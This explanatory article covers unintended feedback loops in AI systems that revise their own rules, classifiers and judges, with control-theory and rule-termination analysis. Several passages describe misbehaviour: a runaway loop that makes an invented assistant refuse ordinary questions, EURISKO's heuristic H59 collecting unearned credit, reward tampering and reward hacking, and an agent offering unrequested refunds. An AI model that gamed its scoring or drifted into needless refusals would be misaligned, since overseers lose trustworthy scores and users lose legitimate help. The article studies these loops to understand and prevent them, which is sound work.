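# Unintended feedback loops in AI systems that revise their own rules and values

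## Self-updating value systems and what a feedback loop in one is

An AI system can hold its values in several parts, such as written instructions, a classifier that scores its answers for harm, and stored notes about what went well before. In most products, people at a company change these parts. Some newer systems change these parts on their own, during use or training. A *self-updating value system* consists of the rules, learned components and update procedure that together decide what an AI system treats as good or allowed, where the system's own operation can change them. An unintended feedback loop occurs in one when a change to one part spreads through the others and comes back to alter the first part, though no designer chose that path or its effect.

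Research on such systems is new. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. Of these, 74% appeared in 2026, though the survey's search method somewhat inflates that share. The vocabulary for loops is much older and comes from control engineering, the study of systems such as thermostats, autopilots and amplifiers.

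### The parts, in one invented assistant

Suppose a chain of hardware shops runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about paint, solvents and power tools. Before every conversation, the software gives a language model a list of rules in plain English, such as "Do not explain how to mix cleaning products." A *rule* is any explicit written instruction or condition that the system consults, such as a line in a system prompt (the standing text that a model receives before the user's first message) or an if-then condition in code.

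The assistant also has two *learned components*, parts whose behaviour comes from training or stored experience. A small classifier reads each question and draft answer and gives a harm score between 0 and 1, and the assistant refuses if the score is above 0.5. A memory stores past conversations and the star ratings customers gave them.

Every night an *update step* turns the current version into the next one. A program prompts the language model to propose edits to the rules based on the day's conversations. It also retrains the classifier, using the questions the assistant refused as examples of harm. To choose among the proposed edits, the program replays a hundred old questions under both the old and the new rules. It scores each answer by predicting its rating from the memory and subtracting the harm score. This calculation is the *judge*, the component that scores outputs or proposed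 changes and so determines what the system keeps. The judge depends on both the memory and the classifier, so a change to either one also changes the judge.

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, makes nearly the same distinctions between rules, the mechanisms that modify rules and the criteria that evaluate a modification. Koch warns that anyone who claims a system revises its own values has to say what counts as the system. If an engineer retrains the classifier by hand once a month, the software alone does not modify itself, but the software and the engineer together do. Koch also points out that a criterion must stay fixed during an evaluation. In the hardware assistant, tonight's judge may approve a rule that produces more refusals. Those refusals go into the classifier's training set and change tomorrow's judge, so an error in tonight's standard can pass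 into tomorrow's.

For AI agents (language models that act through tools), Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write the whole cycle as one equation:

$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the agent's components at task $i$ (its model, memory, tools and workflow), $\tau_i$ for the record of what the agent did, $r_i$ for the feedback it received, and $f$ for the update step. The update forms a loop because the components $\theta_i$ produce the record $\tau_i$ and, where the agent grades its own work, the feedback $r_i$.

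### Feedback loop, gain and fixed point

Caltech's online companion to a control-engineering textbook defines feedback as an interaction in which two or more systems influence each other. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to automated decisions, where a loop exists when the system's output re-enters one of its components as input. For value systems, it is useful to define a *feedback loop* slightly more narrowly, as a chain of influence through which a change in a component comes back to affect that component.

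One such chain in the hardware assistant starts when a rule about solvents becomes stricter and the assistant refuses a few more questions. The nightly retraining counts those questions as harmful. The new classifier then gives a higher harm score to similar questions, such as how to thin varnish, so the assistant refuses them too, and they join the harmful examples the next night. No engineer planned this chain, which exists only because one engineer trained the classifier on refusals, since they needed no extra labelling, and another let the update step edit the rules.

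The amount of feedback matters more than whether there is any. Suppose the stricter rule adds 10 refusals per 1,000 questions, and the retrained classifier adds 5 more. The *gain* is the change that returns after one trip round the loop divided by the change that started it, which here is 0.5. If the gain stays at 0.5, the following nights add 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, and the total approaches 20, twice what the rule alone would have caused. With a gain of 1.2, the nightly additions grow from 12 to 14.4 to 17.3 and keep growing. The tenth night alone adds about 62, and by then the assistant refuses about 320 more questions per 1,000 than it did before the stricter rule.

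A *fixed point* is a state that the update step leaves unchanged. With a gain of 0.5, the assistant approaches a fixed point at 20 extra refusals, where another nightly update would not change its rules or scores.

The refusal loop is *reinforcing*, because an initial change leads to more change in the same direction. In a *correcting* loop, the initial change leads to change in the opposite direction. For example, if customers give refusals one star, a rise in refusals lowers the predicted rating of a refusal, the judge scores looser rules higher, and refusals decline again. Designers often want correcting loops, such as the one in a thermostat. A company that removed every loop through its assistant would also remove the one that lets complaints correct mistakes.

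Pagan and colleagues caution against equating reinforcing loops with instability and correcting loops with stability. Saturation can hold a reinforcing loop within limits, and a correcting loop can be unstable if it reacts too strongly. With a gain of 1.2, for example, 10 refusals too many become 12 too few, then more than 14 too many. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether the system converges, and whether anyone would want the state it converges to.

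Either a feedback loop or its effect can be unintended. Nobody chose the loop in which refusals affect training labels, which in turn affect refusals. The shops did choose to let customer ratings shape the rules, because they wanted satisfied customers. If this also removes safety warnings because customers find them tiresome, that effect is unintended even though the shops chose the loop.

### Runaway, oscillation, drift and lock-in

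*Runaway* is change that grows with each update until something outside the loop stops it. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, the howl grows louder until the amplifier reaches its limit or someone moves the microphone. Pagan and colleagues give predictive policing as the standard example in automated systems, in which the software keeps sending patrols to the same neighbourhoods whatever the actual crime rate, because police record crime where they patrol.

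In *oscillation*, the updates overshoot in one direction and then the other. This can happen with an unfamiliar shower, where the water takes a few seconds to change temperature, so people keep adjusting the tap based on a temperature that is already out of date. An assistant oscillates in the same way when its rules loosen after a month of complaints about refusals, then tighten after a month of complaints about dangerous advice.

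*Drift* is gradual movement away from the starting values, in steps that each look small. A carpenter who cuts forty fence boards, marking each one from the board before it, can match every board to its neighbour within a millimetre and still finish centimetres off. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independent monograph (Kriuk, 2026), lists accumulated small adjustments as a risk of self-modification, along with closed-loop instability and misleading training signals. Drift can happen without a loop, because errors can simply add up, but a loop pushes the errors in a common direction.

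*Lock-in* means settling at a fixed point that is wrong and hard to leave. For example, a diner who has one bad meal on the cook's day off and never returns won't learn that the food is usually better. The hardware assistant is similarly locked in once it refuses every question about varnish, because it no longer collects ratings for good answers to such questions.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) contains a mathematical version of this for groups of people and AI who update on one another's reported beliefs. A matrix records how much weight each member gives to every other member's reports. If its spectral radius (roughly, the gain of the whole group) exceeds 1, at least one member has zero probability of ever settling on the truth, because the group keeps recounting the same evidence. In a group of 100 people and one AI, this happens if the people and the AI discount each other's reports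 by a factor of less than ten. The theorem leaves out forces that pull a group away from lock-in, and the paper treats their interaction with the loop as an open question. The theorem also concerns beliefs about a fact, so applying it to values requires an independent standard of what the right values would be.

This need for a standard is general, because stability does not show that a system is working well. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two nearly equal groups, whose average interest in a video was 0.7 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Users left if the system did not recommend the video to them, and newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current share of users. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89 and stayed there, so the equilibrium was stable but badly skewed.

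In another of their simulations, by contrast, feedback from new clicks corrected the recommender's estimates. The recommender began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2, and after 50,000 steps the bias had fallen to about zero. An observer who treated change as a sign of trouble would have flagged this system, which was improving, and passed the earlier one, which had driven most of a group away. Both results come from toy models whose assumptions the researchers chose, so they show what feedback loops can do but provide little evidence of how often they do it.

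### Faults that resemble a feedback loop

Suppose one night's update deletes the rule about cleaning products by mistake. The harm may be serious, but it is about as serious on the thirtieth day as on the first, and restoring the rule ends it. A bad edit becomes a feedback loop only when its consequences shape later edits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how this happens in agents that write and store reusable skills. A flawed self-evaluation lets a faulty skill into the library, the skill then influences how the agent writes new ones, and the original error may grow. Deleting the first faulty skill at that point leaves the later skills it influenced in place.

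A wrong objective that stays fixed is harder to distinguish from an unintended feedback loop, because the system usually pursues that objective through a loop. If the judge counted only star ratings, and customers liked flattery, the assistant would flatter more each week until extra flattery stopped raising its ratings. That loop works as designed, like a working thermostat set too high. The fault is in the objective, which was wrong before the first update.

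Chen and colleagues use the term "frame lock-in" for loops that are grounded, honest, diverse and stable, but still optimise an objective that is no longer worth optimising. They argue that no measurement a loop makes of itself can reveal this problem, though such measurements can reveal others, such as a collapse in the variety of outputs. Their term includes loops whose objective never changed, whereas lock-in as defined above covers only cases where the updates themselves brought the system to a stable but wrong state.

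In reward tampering, an agent deliberately interferes with the mechanism that produces its reward to get more of it, as the hardware assistant would if it wrote five-star ratings into its own memory. The refusal loop involves no such aim, and every part of it does the job its engineers gave it. Chen and colleagues note that when a self-grading model's generator and evaluator share weights (the numbers that training adjusts), their biases correlate, and the loop can reward the mistakes the model is most confident about. The survey treats reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a judge's flaws, as a special case of this self-confirming loop, which "needs no adversary". Tampering can still start a loop if the forged ratings raise the judge's score for whichever rule permitted the forgery, because the next update will then keep that rule.

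### Present systems with these parts

Agents that write to their own memory are already in ordinary use. OpenClaw is open-source software that connects messaging apps to an AI agent on the user's computer. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, describes the agents as persistent and continuously adapting. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* is a starting text for the file that holds an agent's character and limits. It ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve" and instructs the agent to tell the user about any change. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the software puts such files into the system prompt, so anything the agent writes in them becomes an instruction to it later. The documentation advises users to use this file for voice, stance and style and to keep operating rules in a separate one, but the template contains a rule against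 leaking private information.

A feedback loop can form even if an agent never edits a rule. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes shared memory as implicit self-modification, because the agents' earlier text influences their later text even though their weights don't change. Shao and colleagues give the example of a service agent that learns from memory that refunds earn good feedback and starts offering them unasked.

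So far, models have edited their own prompts mainly in experiments. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models the tools to rewrite their own system prompts and to decide when to stop. In training, the clearest case is the self-rewarding method that Chen and colleagues describe, in which one model both writes answers and scores them, so each round of training changes how it scores as well as how it writes.

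Researchers disagree about how many of these systems revise their own standard of judgement. Chen and colleagues find that nearly all the work they surveyed improves a system against a fixed evaluator, with people auditing the results. They find that systems which rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review are rare, though they list several from 2026 that evolve their own scoring rubrics or judges. Koch finds no uncontroversial current example, because such revisions are normally governed by designers or by a higher criterion that the designers hold fixed. The two assessments are compatible if a judge can change within a procedure that people have fixed, as it does in self-rewarding training and in the hardware assistant. A judge that changes as a side effect of other updates is enough to create a feedback loop, and this is the more likely case today.

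## Loops among written rules

Feedback loops can form among written rules alone, with no classifier or memory involved. The best-known case comes from EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat of Stanford University conceived in 1976 to discover new concepts and new heuristics (rules of thumb). In 1981 and 1982 it designed the fleets that won the national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes two faults that arose when the program's heuristics acted on one another.

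### EURISKO's heuristics

EURISKO stored its heuristics, which were if-then rules, in the same format as its other concepts, as records with labelled slots. A heuristic could therefore examine, change or produce other heuristics. Each record's Worth slot held a number from 0 to 1000 for how useful the record had been, and its MyCreator slot named the person or heuristic that had made it. The program preferred to run the rule with the higher Worth when other considerations were equal.

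One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, H59, quickly reached almost the highest possible Worth. Lenat could not at first see why, but after watching it closely he found that whenever the program made a conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) gives a slightly different version, in which the heuristic picked out the new concepts with the highest Worth and wrote its name into their MyCreator slots. In both accounts the heuristic did nothing useful and gained Worth from the work of other rules. This required no intention to cheat, because EURISKO generated many variants and favoured those with high scores, and a rule could score highly by collecting credit.

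Lenat found this type of fault hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He settled on a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This was an early *protected layer*, meaning code, rules or criteria that a system's own update step cannot change.

The other fault arose during an experiment that Lenat considered ill-advised. EURISKO produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and the program happened to delete it as one of the first, which stopped the deletions. If the program had reached it last, all the other machine-made heuristics would already have been deleted.

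Both stories are anecdotes that Lenat tells in a few sentences, without logs or counts. During the Traveller work, he also reviewed the program's results each morning, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked, and he claimed about 60% of the credit for the first tournament win. It is therefore hard to know how far such loops would have gone without him. Other people can now examine the program, because its long-missing code turned up in public archives, as White_Flame describes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. seveno4's *EURISKO* repository has a copy that runs on Medley Interlisp, a revived version of an old programming environment.

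### Triggering, credit and creation

Rules can affect one another in at least three ways, and each allows a different kind of loop.

In a *triggering loop*, one rule's action satisfies another rule's condition, and the chain eventually returns to the first rule. Johnson reports that EURISKO sometimes produced a "mutant" heuristic that did little except trigger itself again. The usual symptom is a run that does not end. Lenat's program recorded the mean and variance of the time and memory each function used, so it could detect when a run was taking suspiciously long. This worked even for loops with no obvious recursion in the code. For simulated battles, Lenat also added a heuristic that projected a draw if the relative strength of the two fleets barely changed for several rounds. Either method can be wrong, since a slow run may still finish and a stalemate may still break.

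In a *credit loop*, rules change the scores that determine how much influence each rule has. H59 was in such a loop, because credit raised its Worth and a higher Worth gave it priority over other rules. The symptom was a high score that nobody could explain. Running times would probably not have exposed the loop, since writing a name into a list takes almost no time and the rest of the program ran as usual.

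In a *creation loop*, rules add, edit or delete rules, including the ones that govern later additions and deletions. The purge heuristic is an example, but so is some of EURISKO's most useful behaviour. In one run, a heuristic for generalising successful rules led the program to replace AND with OR in rule H12's preliminary test of relevance. The new version passed that test much more often but was truly relevant no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against replacing AND with OR in a rule's conditions. Most of these were likely to be too sweeping, so the program followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept one and a variant of another. This correcting loop worked because the program tested each new prohibition before relying on it.

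Creation loops worked less well when they reached EURISKO's control code. Lenat had stored this code where the program could edit it, so that it could improve how it chose tasks and rules. He reports that such edits "always resulted in bugs".

A rule may be part of more than one kind of loop. In EURISKO, a record of successful use was a reason to generalise a heuristic, so a rule with undeserved credit could also have become a model for new rules.

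### The triggering graph

Researchers have studied triggering loops most closely in active databases, which store rules and run them automatically when the data change. A bank might have one rule that lowers the interest rate on small accounts and another that raises any rate that falls below a minimum. Before installing such rules, engineers need to know whether they could trigger each other forever.

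The standard tool for checking whether rules can loop is the *triggering graph*. Each node is a rule, and an arrow runs from one rule to another if the first rule's action can make the second fire. If the graph has no cycle, the rules must eventually stop firing. An endless run would need an endless chain of rules triggering one another, and with a finite number of rules, that chain would have to return to an earlier rule, forming a cycle.

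Suppose the hardware shops' assistant applies the first four rules below to every draft answer, in any order, until none of their conditions holds. An engineer later adds the fifth.

| Rule | If | Then | Can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | the draft describes a job with solvents and has no warning | add a warning | Reasons |
| Reasons | a warning gives no reason | add a reason | Honesty |
| Honesty | nobody has checked the reason against the product's data sheet | check it, correct it and mark it as checked | Care |
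| Care | the draft has a checked reason but offers no safer product | offer one | none of the first four |
| Brevity | the draft has a warning and exceeds 100 words | delete the warning, its reason and the offer | Safety |

The arrows among the first four rules form a straight line from Safety to Care. Each rule fires at most once per draft, so the process ends after at most four firings.

Brevity completes a cycle because the other rules can lengthen the draft, and shortening it removes the warning that Safety requires. For example, a draft about thinning varnish might start at 80 words. The warning adds 10 words, the reason 8 and the offer 12, for a total of 110. Applying Brevity cuts the draft back to 80 words, applying Safety restores the warning, and the assistant never sends an answer. Each of the five rules looks reasonable, and nobody reviewing Brevity by itself would find the problem.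 A system that writes its own rules would need to redraw the graph after every addition.

If the draft starts at 60 words, the same additions bring it to 90, so Brevity never fires and the rules stop after four steps. A cycle in the graph therefore means only that the graph doesn't rule out an endless run, which is a reason to look more closely. If the graph has no cycle, the rules are guaranteed to stop.

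### Ruling out false alarms

The graph gives fewer false alarms when an engineer draws the arrows more carefully. One crude method draws an arrow whenever a rule changes data that another rule reads. Baralis and Widom (1994) improved on such tests in *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems* by working out how the change would affect the other rule's condition.

In one of Baralis and Widom's examples, a bank rule sets the interest rate to 0% on any account with a balance below 500 and a rate above 0%. Another rule raises any rate between 1% and 2% to 2%. An older test flagged a possible endless loop because both rules read and change the rate. Baralis and Widom's method draws an arrow from each rule to any rule it might set off. The second rule can set off the first, but the first cannot set off the second because 0% does not lie between 1% and 2%. That leaves one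 arrow and no cycle. The method may draw an arrow that no actual data would produce, but it does not miss a real one.

The method relies on conditions that software can compare exactly, such as "balance below 500". Plain-English rules for a language model have no such conditions. Whether a reworded warning still counts as a warning depends on how the model reads it, so anyone drawing a triggering graph for a system prompt has to estimate some of the arrows.

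Some rules trigger themselves repeatedly but eventually stop. Debray and Hickey, in *Constraint-Based Termination Analysis for Cyclic Active Database Rules*, discuss a rule that cuts every salary by 10% whenever the average salary exceeds 100. If the average starts at 150, the rule fires four times and leaves it at about 98. If the threshold is 0, the rule never stops, at least in exact arithmetic, because repeated 10% cuts never reduce a positive number to zero.

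A bonus makes the difference harder to spot. Suppose each round cuts salaries by 10% and then adds a fixed bonus. With a bonus of 9, an average that starts at 150 falls towards 90 and drops below the threshold of 100 after 18 rounds. With a bonus of 10, the average falls towards 100 without ever reaching it, so the rule fires forever. The triggering graph is the same in all these cases, a single node with an arrow to itself.

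Debray and Hickey therefore attach numbers to the graph. For each rule they record upper and lower bounds on the values it can leave behind, and then combine these bounds around the cycle. In one of their examples, the first rule leaves $x$ at no more than $2y - z$, the second leaves $z$ at no less than $y - x$, and the third leaves $y$ at no more than $x + 5$. Substituting for $z$ gives

$$2y - (y - x) = y + x,$$

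and substituting for $y$ gives $2x + 5$, so one trip round the cycle takes $x$ to at most $2x + 5$. The analysis then asks whether repeated trips must eventually make a rule's condition false. This works for numerical changes simple enough to solve, and where it fails, the engineer is left with an unexplained cycle.

Even an accurate triggering graph would not capture H59's effect, because its arrows show only which rules can make others fire. H59 changed which rule the program preferred when several could fire. Baralis and Widom leave such priorities out of their analysis and name them as future work. To find credit loops, an engineer would have to add arrows for changes to scores, much as a graph of a whole value system would need arrows for its learned components.

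### Rules whose order matters

A set of rules that always stops can still give different results depending on which rule fires first. Rules are *confluent* if the final state never depends on the order in which they fire.

Suppose a draft answer recommends a solvent-based varnish that is out of stock. One of the assistant's rules replaces out-of-stock products with the nearest alternative, in this case a water-based varnish. Another adds a solvent warning if the recommended product contains solvent. If the replacement happens first, the answer has no warning. If the warning is added first, the answer recommends a water-based varnish but warns about solvent fumes. In either order, the rules stop applying after a step or two, so a test for endless runs would not detect this problem.

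Baralis and Widom prove that rules are confluent if every pair of them *commutes*, meaning that running the two in either order gives the same result. To show that two rules commute, they check that neither can switch the other on or off or change what the other's action does. For example, the rule that sets small accounts to 0% commutes with a rule that raises rates for San Francisco customers with balances above 5,000. Both change interest rates, but no account qualifies for both.

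The test can reject harmless rules. The two bank rules from the earlier example fail it because one can switch the other on, yet an account with a balance of 400 and a rate of 1.5% ends at 0% whichever rule runs first. Confluence also does not guarantee that the rules stop, since a rule that triggers itself forever commutes with itself.

If a system that updates its own values lacks confluence, the same rules and evidence can lead to different values depending on the order in which it applies the rules. EURISKO's purge is an extreme case, since whether the other machine-made heuristics survived depended on when the program deleted the one that prompted the purge. Lack of confluence also makes faults harder to trace, because an engineer who replays the same updates in another order may never see the error.

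### Rules that depend on their own absence

Some rules define what is true instead of carrying out an action, as in a *logic program*, where a statement holds only if some rule derives it from the facts. In such a program, a loop can leave a rule without any consistent meaning. The simplest case is "p if not p". If p is false, the rule makes it true. If p is true, no rule supports it any longer, so it should be false. (Ordinary logic has no such trouble, because there the sentence simply implies that p is true.)

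Two sensible rules can combine into one that nobody would write on purpose. Suppose one rule classifies a question as routine if the assistant has not flagged it for human review. Another flags routine questions, because people with bad intentions tend to disguise their questions as routine. Together, the rules flag a question if it is not flagged. If a nightly program applied them in turn to the previous night's labels, it would flag the question one night and clear it the next, oscillating without any learned component.

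*Stratification* prevents this by arranging the rules in layers. A rule may apply "not" only to statements that lower layers have already settled. For example, the lowest layer might define which answers are forbidden, and the layer above might allow every answer that is not forbidden. The program works out all the forbidden answers before it applies "not". A stratified program has a single standard meaning, and software can test for stratification by checking that no cycle of definitions passes through a "not".

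Two rules also fail the test if each applies unless the other does. For example, an assistant might be told to follow the customer's preference unless the safety rule applies, and to apply the safety rule unless it is following the customer's preference. It would be consistent for either rule to apply without the other, and the rules don't determine which one should. In practice, the outcome may depend on which rule the software evaluates first.

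Stratification, like a ban on cycles in the triggering graph, excludes some harmless rules. For example, a position in a game is naturally defined as winning if some move leads to a position that is not winning for the opponent. Stratification excludes this definition because it depends on its own negation, but the definition gives a clear answer for every position in a finite game where positions cannot recur.

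### Why no test can settle every case

Better analysis can explain more cycles, but no procedure can correctly decide, for every set of rules, whether applying them will ever stop if the rules can create unlimited new data and so carry out any computation.

The proof is the standard one for the *halting problem*. Suppose a perfect checker could always report correctly whether any set of rules would stop on any starting data. An engineer could then write a set of rules called Contrary, which takes the text of a rule set and uses the checker to find out whether that rule set would stop if it started on its own text. If the checker reports "stops", Contrary enters an endless cycle, and if it reports "runs forever", Contrary stops. When Contrary is started on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the checker reports about that run, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

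*Rice's theorem* extends the result from stopping to every non-trivial property of what a program computes (one that some programs have and others lack). No procedure can determine, for every unrestricted rule set, whether that rule set would ever approve an answer that explains how to mix cleaning products. The theorem does not cover properties of the rules' text, such as the number of rules, and it does not rule out answering bounded questions. For example, anyone can check whether a given run stops within a million firings by running it and counting.

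Restrictions on the rules or the data can make the problem solvable. In *Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules*, Ludäscher and Lausen study a database rule language called Statelog. An algorithm can decide whether a Statelog program stops on a particular database, but not whether it stops on all possible databases. If rules can only rearrange a fixed stock of values, the database has a finite number of possible states, so a run that never stops must eventually repeat one. But the number of states can be enormous. Ludäscher and Lausen place the problem among the hardest solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for such problems.

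Bailey, Dong and Ramamohanarao (1998), in *Decidability and Undecidability Results for the Termination Problem of Active Database Rules*, looked for the point at which a rule language becomes too powerful for any general method to check whether its rules stop on every database. They examined languages in which each update depends on only one basic condition, and others in which rules can change only single-column tables. In both families they found checkable and uncheckable languages close to that point. The largest checkable class in their later paper, *On the Decidability of the Termination Problem of Active Database Systems* (2004), can still express some useful tasks, such as ensuring that every order belongs to a listed customer and repairing entries that do not.

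EURISKO's heuristics could modify the code that ran them, which is far more freedom than any of these languages allow. With rules that free, Lenat could suspect an endless loop from his records of running times, but no general test could have confirmed it in every case.

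## When repeated updates settle, oscillate or run away

There is no general test for whether freely written rules will ever stop. But if the value in question can be measured as a number, and each update changes that number in a regular way, we can use simple algebra to work out the effect of many updates.

### One number

Let $x$ be the number of questions per 1,000 that the hardware assistant refuses, and suppose each night's update produces

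$$x' = a + gx.$$

Here $x'$ is the next day's figure, $a$ is the part that does not depend on earlier refusals, and $g$ is the gain. At a fixed point $x'$ equals $x$, so $x = a + gx$, which gives

$$x^* = \frac{a}{1-g}.$$

Subtracting the fixed point from both sides of the update leaves $x' - x^* = g(x - x^*)$. Each nightly update therefore multiplies the distance from the fixed point by $g$. In the table, the fixed point is always 20 and the assistant starts one refusal above it.

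| Gain | $a$ | Start | Night 1 | Night 2 | Night 3 | Night 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 21 | 20.5 | 20.25 | 20.13 | 20.00 |
| −1.2 | 44 | 21 | 18.8 | 21.44 | 18.27 | 26.19 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 21 | 21.1 | 21.21 | 21.33 | 22.59 |

With a gain of 0.5, the number of refusals settles. With a gain of −1.2, every update overcorrects, and by the seventeenth night the formula gives a negative number of refusals. The actual number can't go below 0, so it stops there, jumps to 44 the next night, and alternates between the two from then on.

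With a gain of 1.1, the distance from the fixed point doubles about once a week, and by night 73 the assistant refuses every question, even though this gain looks the least alarming over the first ten nights. If the assistant had started at 19 instead of 21, it would have stopped refusing questions altogether by night 32.

The number settles from any starting point when $g$ lies between −1 and 1. At exactly −1 it alternates between two values forever, and at exactly 1 it moves by $a$ every night. A gain slightly below 1 is stable but still troublesome, because the number settles at $a/(1-g)$, which is $20a$ when $g$ is 0.95.

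The same factor magnifies errors in the updates. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) gives a bound for several models that retrain on data they jointly influence. If each retraining misses its intended result by at most $\eta$, the models end up within $\eta/(1-\alpha)$ of their equilibrium, where $\alpha$ is an upper limit on the gain. An error of one refusal a night could leave the assistant 2 refusals away from equilibrium at a gain of 0.5, or 20 away at 0.95.

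In practice the gain is rarely constant. Suppose the update squares the number of refusals and divides by 100. It then has fixed points at 0 refusals, where the gain is 0, and at 100, where the gain is 2. An assistant that starts at 90 refusals goes to 81, 66, 43 and on towards 0. One that starts at 110 goes to 121, 146, 214 and 459, and refuses everything on the fifth night. An engineer who tested only small disturbances around 0 would miss this runaway growth and conclude that the system was stable.

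### Two components and delays

Now let $x$ measure how much stricter the assistant's rules are than at their fixed point, and let $y$ measure the same for its classifier. Each night, each component keeps half of its own deviation and picks up 0.8 of the other's:

$$x' = 0.5x + 0.8y, \qquad y' = 0.8x + 0.5y.$$

If an engineer held the classifier at its fixed point, the rules' deviation would halve every night. The classifier's deviation would also halve every night if the rules were held at theirs. When both update, however, a deviation of 1 in the rules alone becomes 0.5 in the rules and 0.8 in the classifier after one night, 0.89 and 0.80 after two, and 1.09 and 1.11 after three. By the tenth night both deviations are near 6.9.

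Adding and subtracting the two equations shows why. The sum $x + y$ grows by a factor of 1.3 each night, while the difference $x - y$ is multiplied by −0.3 and soon disappears. These factors are the *eigenvalues* of the update, the numbers by which it multiplies patterns that it otherwise leaves unchanged, such as "both components equally too strict". The *spectral radius* is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, and a linear system settles from every starting point only if its spectral radius is below 1. Here it is 1.3, and with self-influence at 0.5, the cross-influence would have to be below 0.5 each way for the system to settle.

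One-way influence cannot cause this kind of runaway. If the rules affect the classifier but not the reverse, both eigenvalues are 0.5, however strong the link. The deviation may still grow before it shrinks. With a one-way influence of 5, a deviation of 1 in the rules pushes the classifier to 5, 5, 3.75 and then 2.5, so the first night's change would look like the start of a runaway.

Links with opposite signs can produce oscillation. If stricter rules tighten the classifier by 0.9 while a stricter classifier loosens the rules by 0.9, both oscillate, and the swings grow by about 3% a night.

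The same algebra works for any number of components, with a matrix $B$ of influences in place of $g$. It also applies to some systems that look nonlinear. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) examines classifiers that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, where publishing the estimate changes that probability along an S-shaped curve. If the change is linear in log-odds (a scale that stretches probabilities near 0 and 1), retraining with the usual loss follows the linear model exactly. The fixed point is $(I-B)^{-1}s$, the matrix form of $a/(1-g)$.

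A delay can make a correcting loop unstable. Suppose a nightly update measures the assistant's excess refusals and subtracts 1.2 times that number. With current measurements, 10 too many becomes 2 too few, then 0.4 too many, and the loop settles. If the measurements arrive one night late, 10 too many becomes 2 too few, then 14 too few, 12 too few, 5 too many and 19 too many, and the swings keep growing. The loop settles only if the correction factor is below 2 with no delay, below 1 with a delay of one night, and below about 0.24 with a delay of six nights. A delay slows a reinforcing loop but doesn't stop it. If refusals take a week to reach the training data, a gain of 1.1 increases the deviation by 10% each week instead of each night.

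### The contraction mapping theorem

The *contraction mapping theorem*, which Stefan Banach proved in 1922, extends the idea of a gain below 1 to updates of almost any kind. It requires a way to measure the distance $d$ between two states of the system. An update $T$ is a *contraction* if there is a number $q$ below 1 such that, for every pair of states $u$ and $v$,

$$d(T(u), T(v)) \le q \, d(u, v).$$

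Suppose the space of states is complete, meaning that every sequence whose points eventually all get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Then the update has exactly one fixed point. Repeated updates approach it from every starting state, and after $n$ updates the distance to it is at most $q^n$ times the original distance.

Each step is at most $q < 1$ times as long as the one before, so the steps add up to a finite distance and the system converges to a point. There can't be two fixed points, because the update would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are.

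The same $q$ must work for every pair. For example, the update $x' = x + 1/x$ brings any two numbers of 1 or more closer together, but the shrinkage becomes negligible as the numbers grow, so no single $q$ below 1 works for all pairs. Starting from 1, the value grows without limit even though each step is smaller than the last. It reaches about 14 after 100 updates and about 141 after 10,000.

Contraction guarantees that repeated updates settle, but they can also settle without it. The classifier that grew to 5 eventually settled, even though the first update moved it farther from the fixed point by any ordinary measure of distance.

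### Models that change their own data

The best-developed application of this theorem in machine learning is to *performative* predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2021), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when a model that is repeatedly retrained on the outcomes it influences will settle.

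Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on a data point $z$. Retraining picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)} \, \ell(z;\theta).$$

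The theorem uses three quantities:

- The loss is *γ-strongly convex* if, as a function of the parameters, it curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ means a more sharply defined minimum.
- The loss is *β-jointly smooth* if its slope with respect to the parameters changes by at most $\beta$ times any change in the parameters or in the data point.
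- The data are *ε-sensitive* if moving the parameters by some distance shifts the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ times that distance. The shift is measured in earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

If two models differ by a distance of 1, the data they produce differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the slope of the average loss differs by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$, its minimum moves by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Retraining is therefore a contraction if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, and it converges to a unique *performatively stable* point, a model that would stay the same if retrained on its own data.

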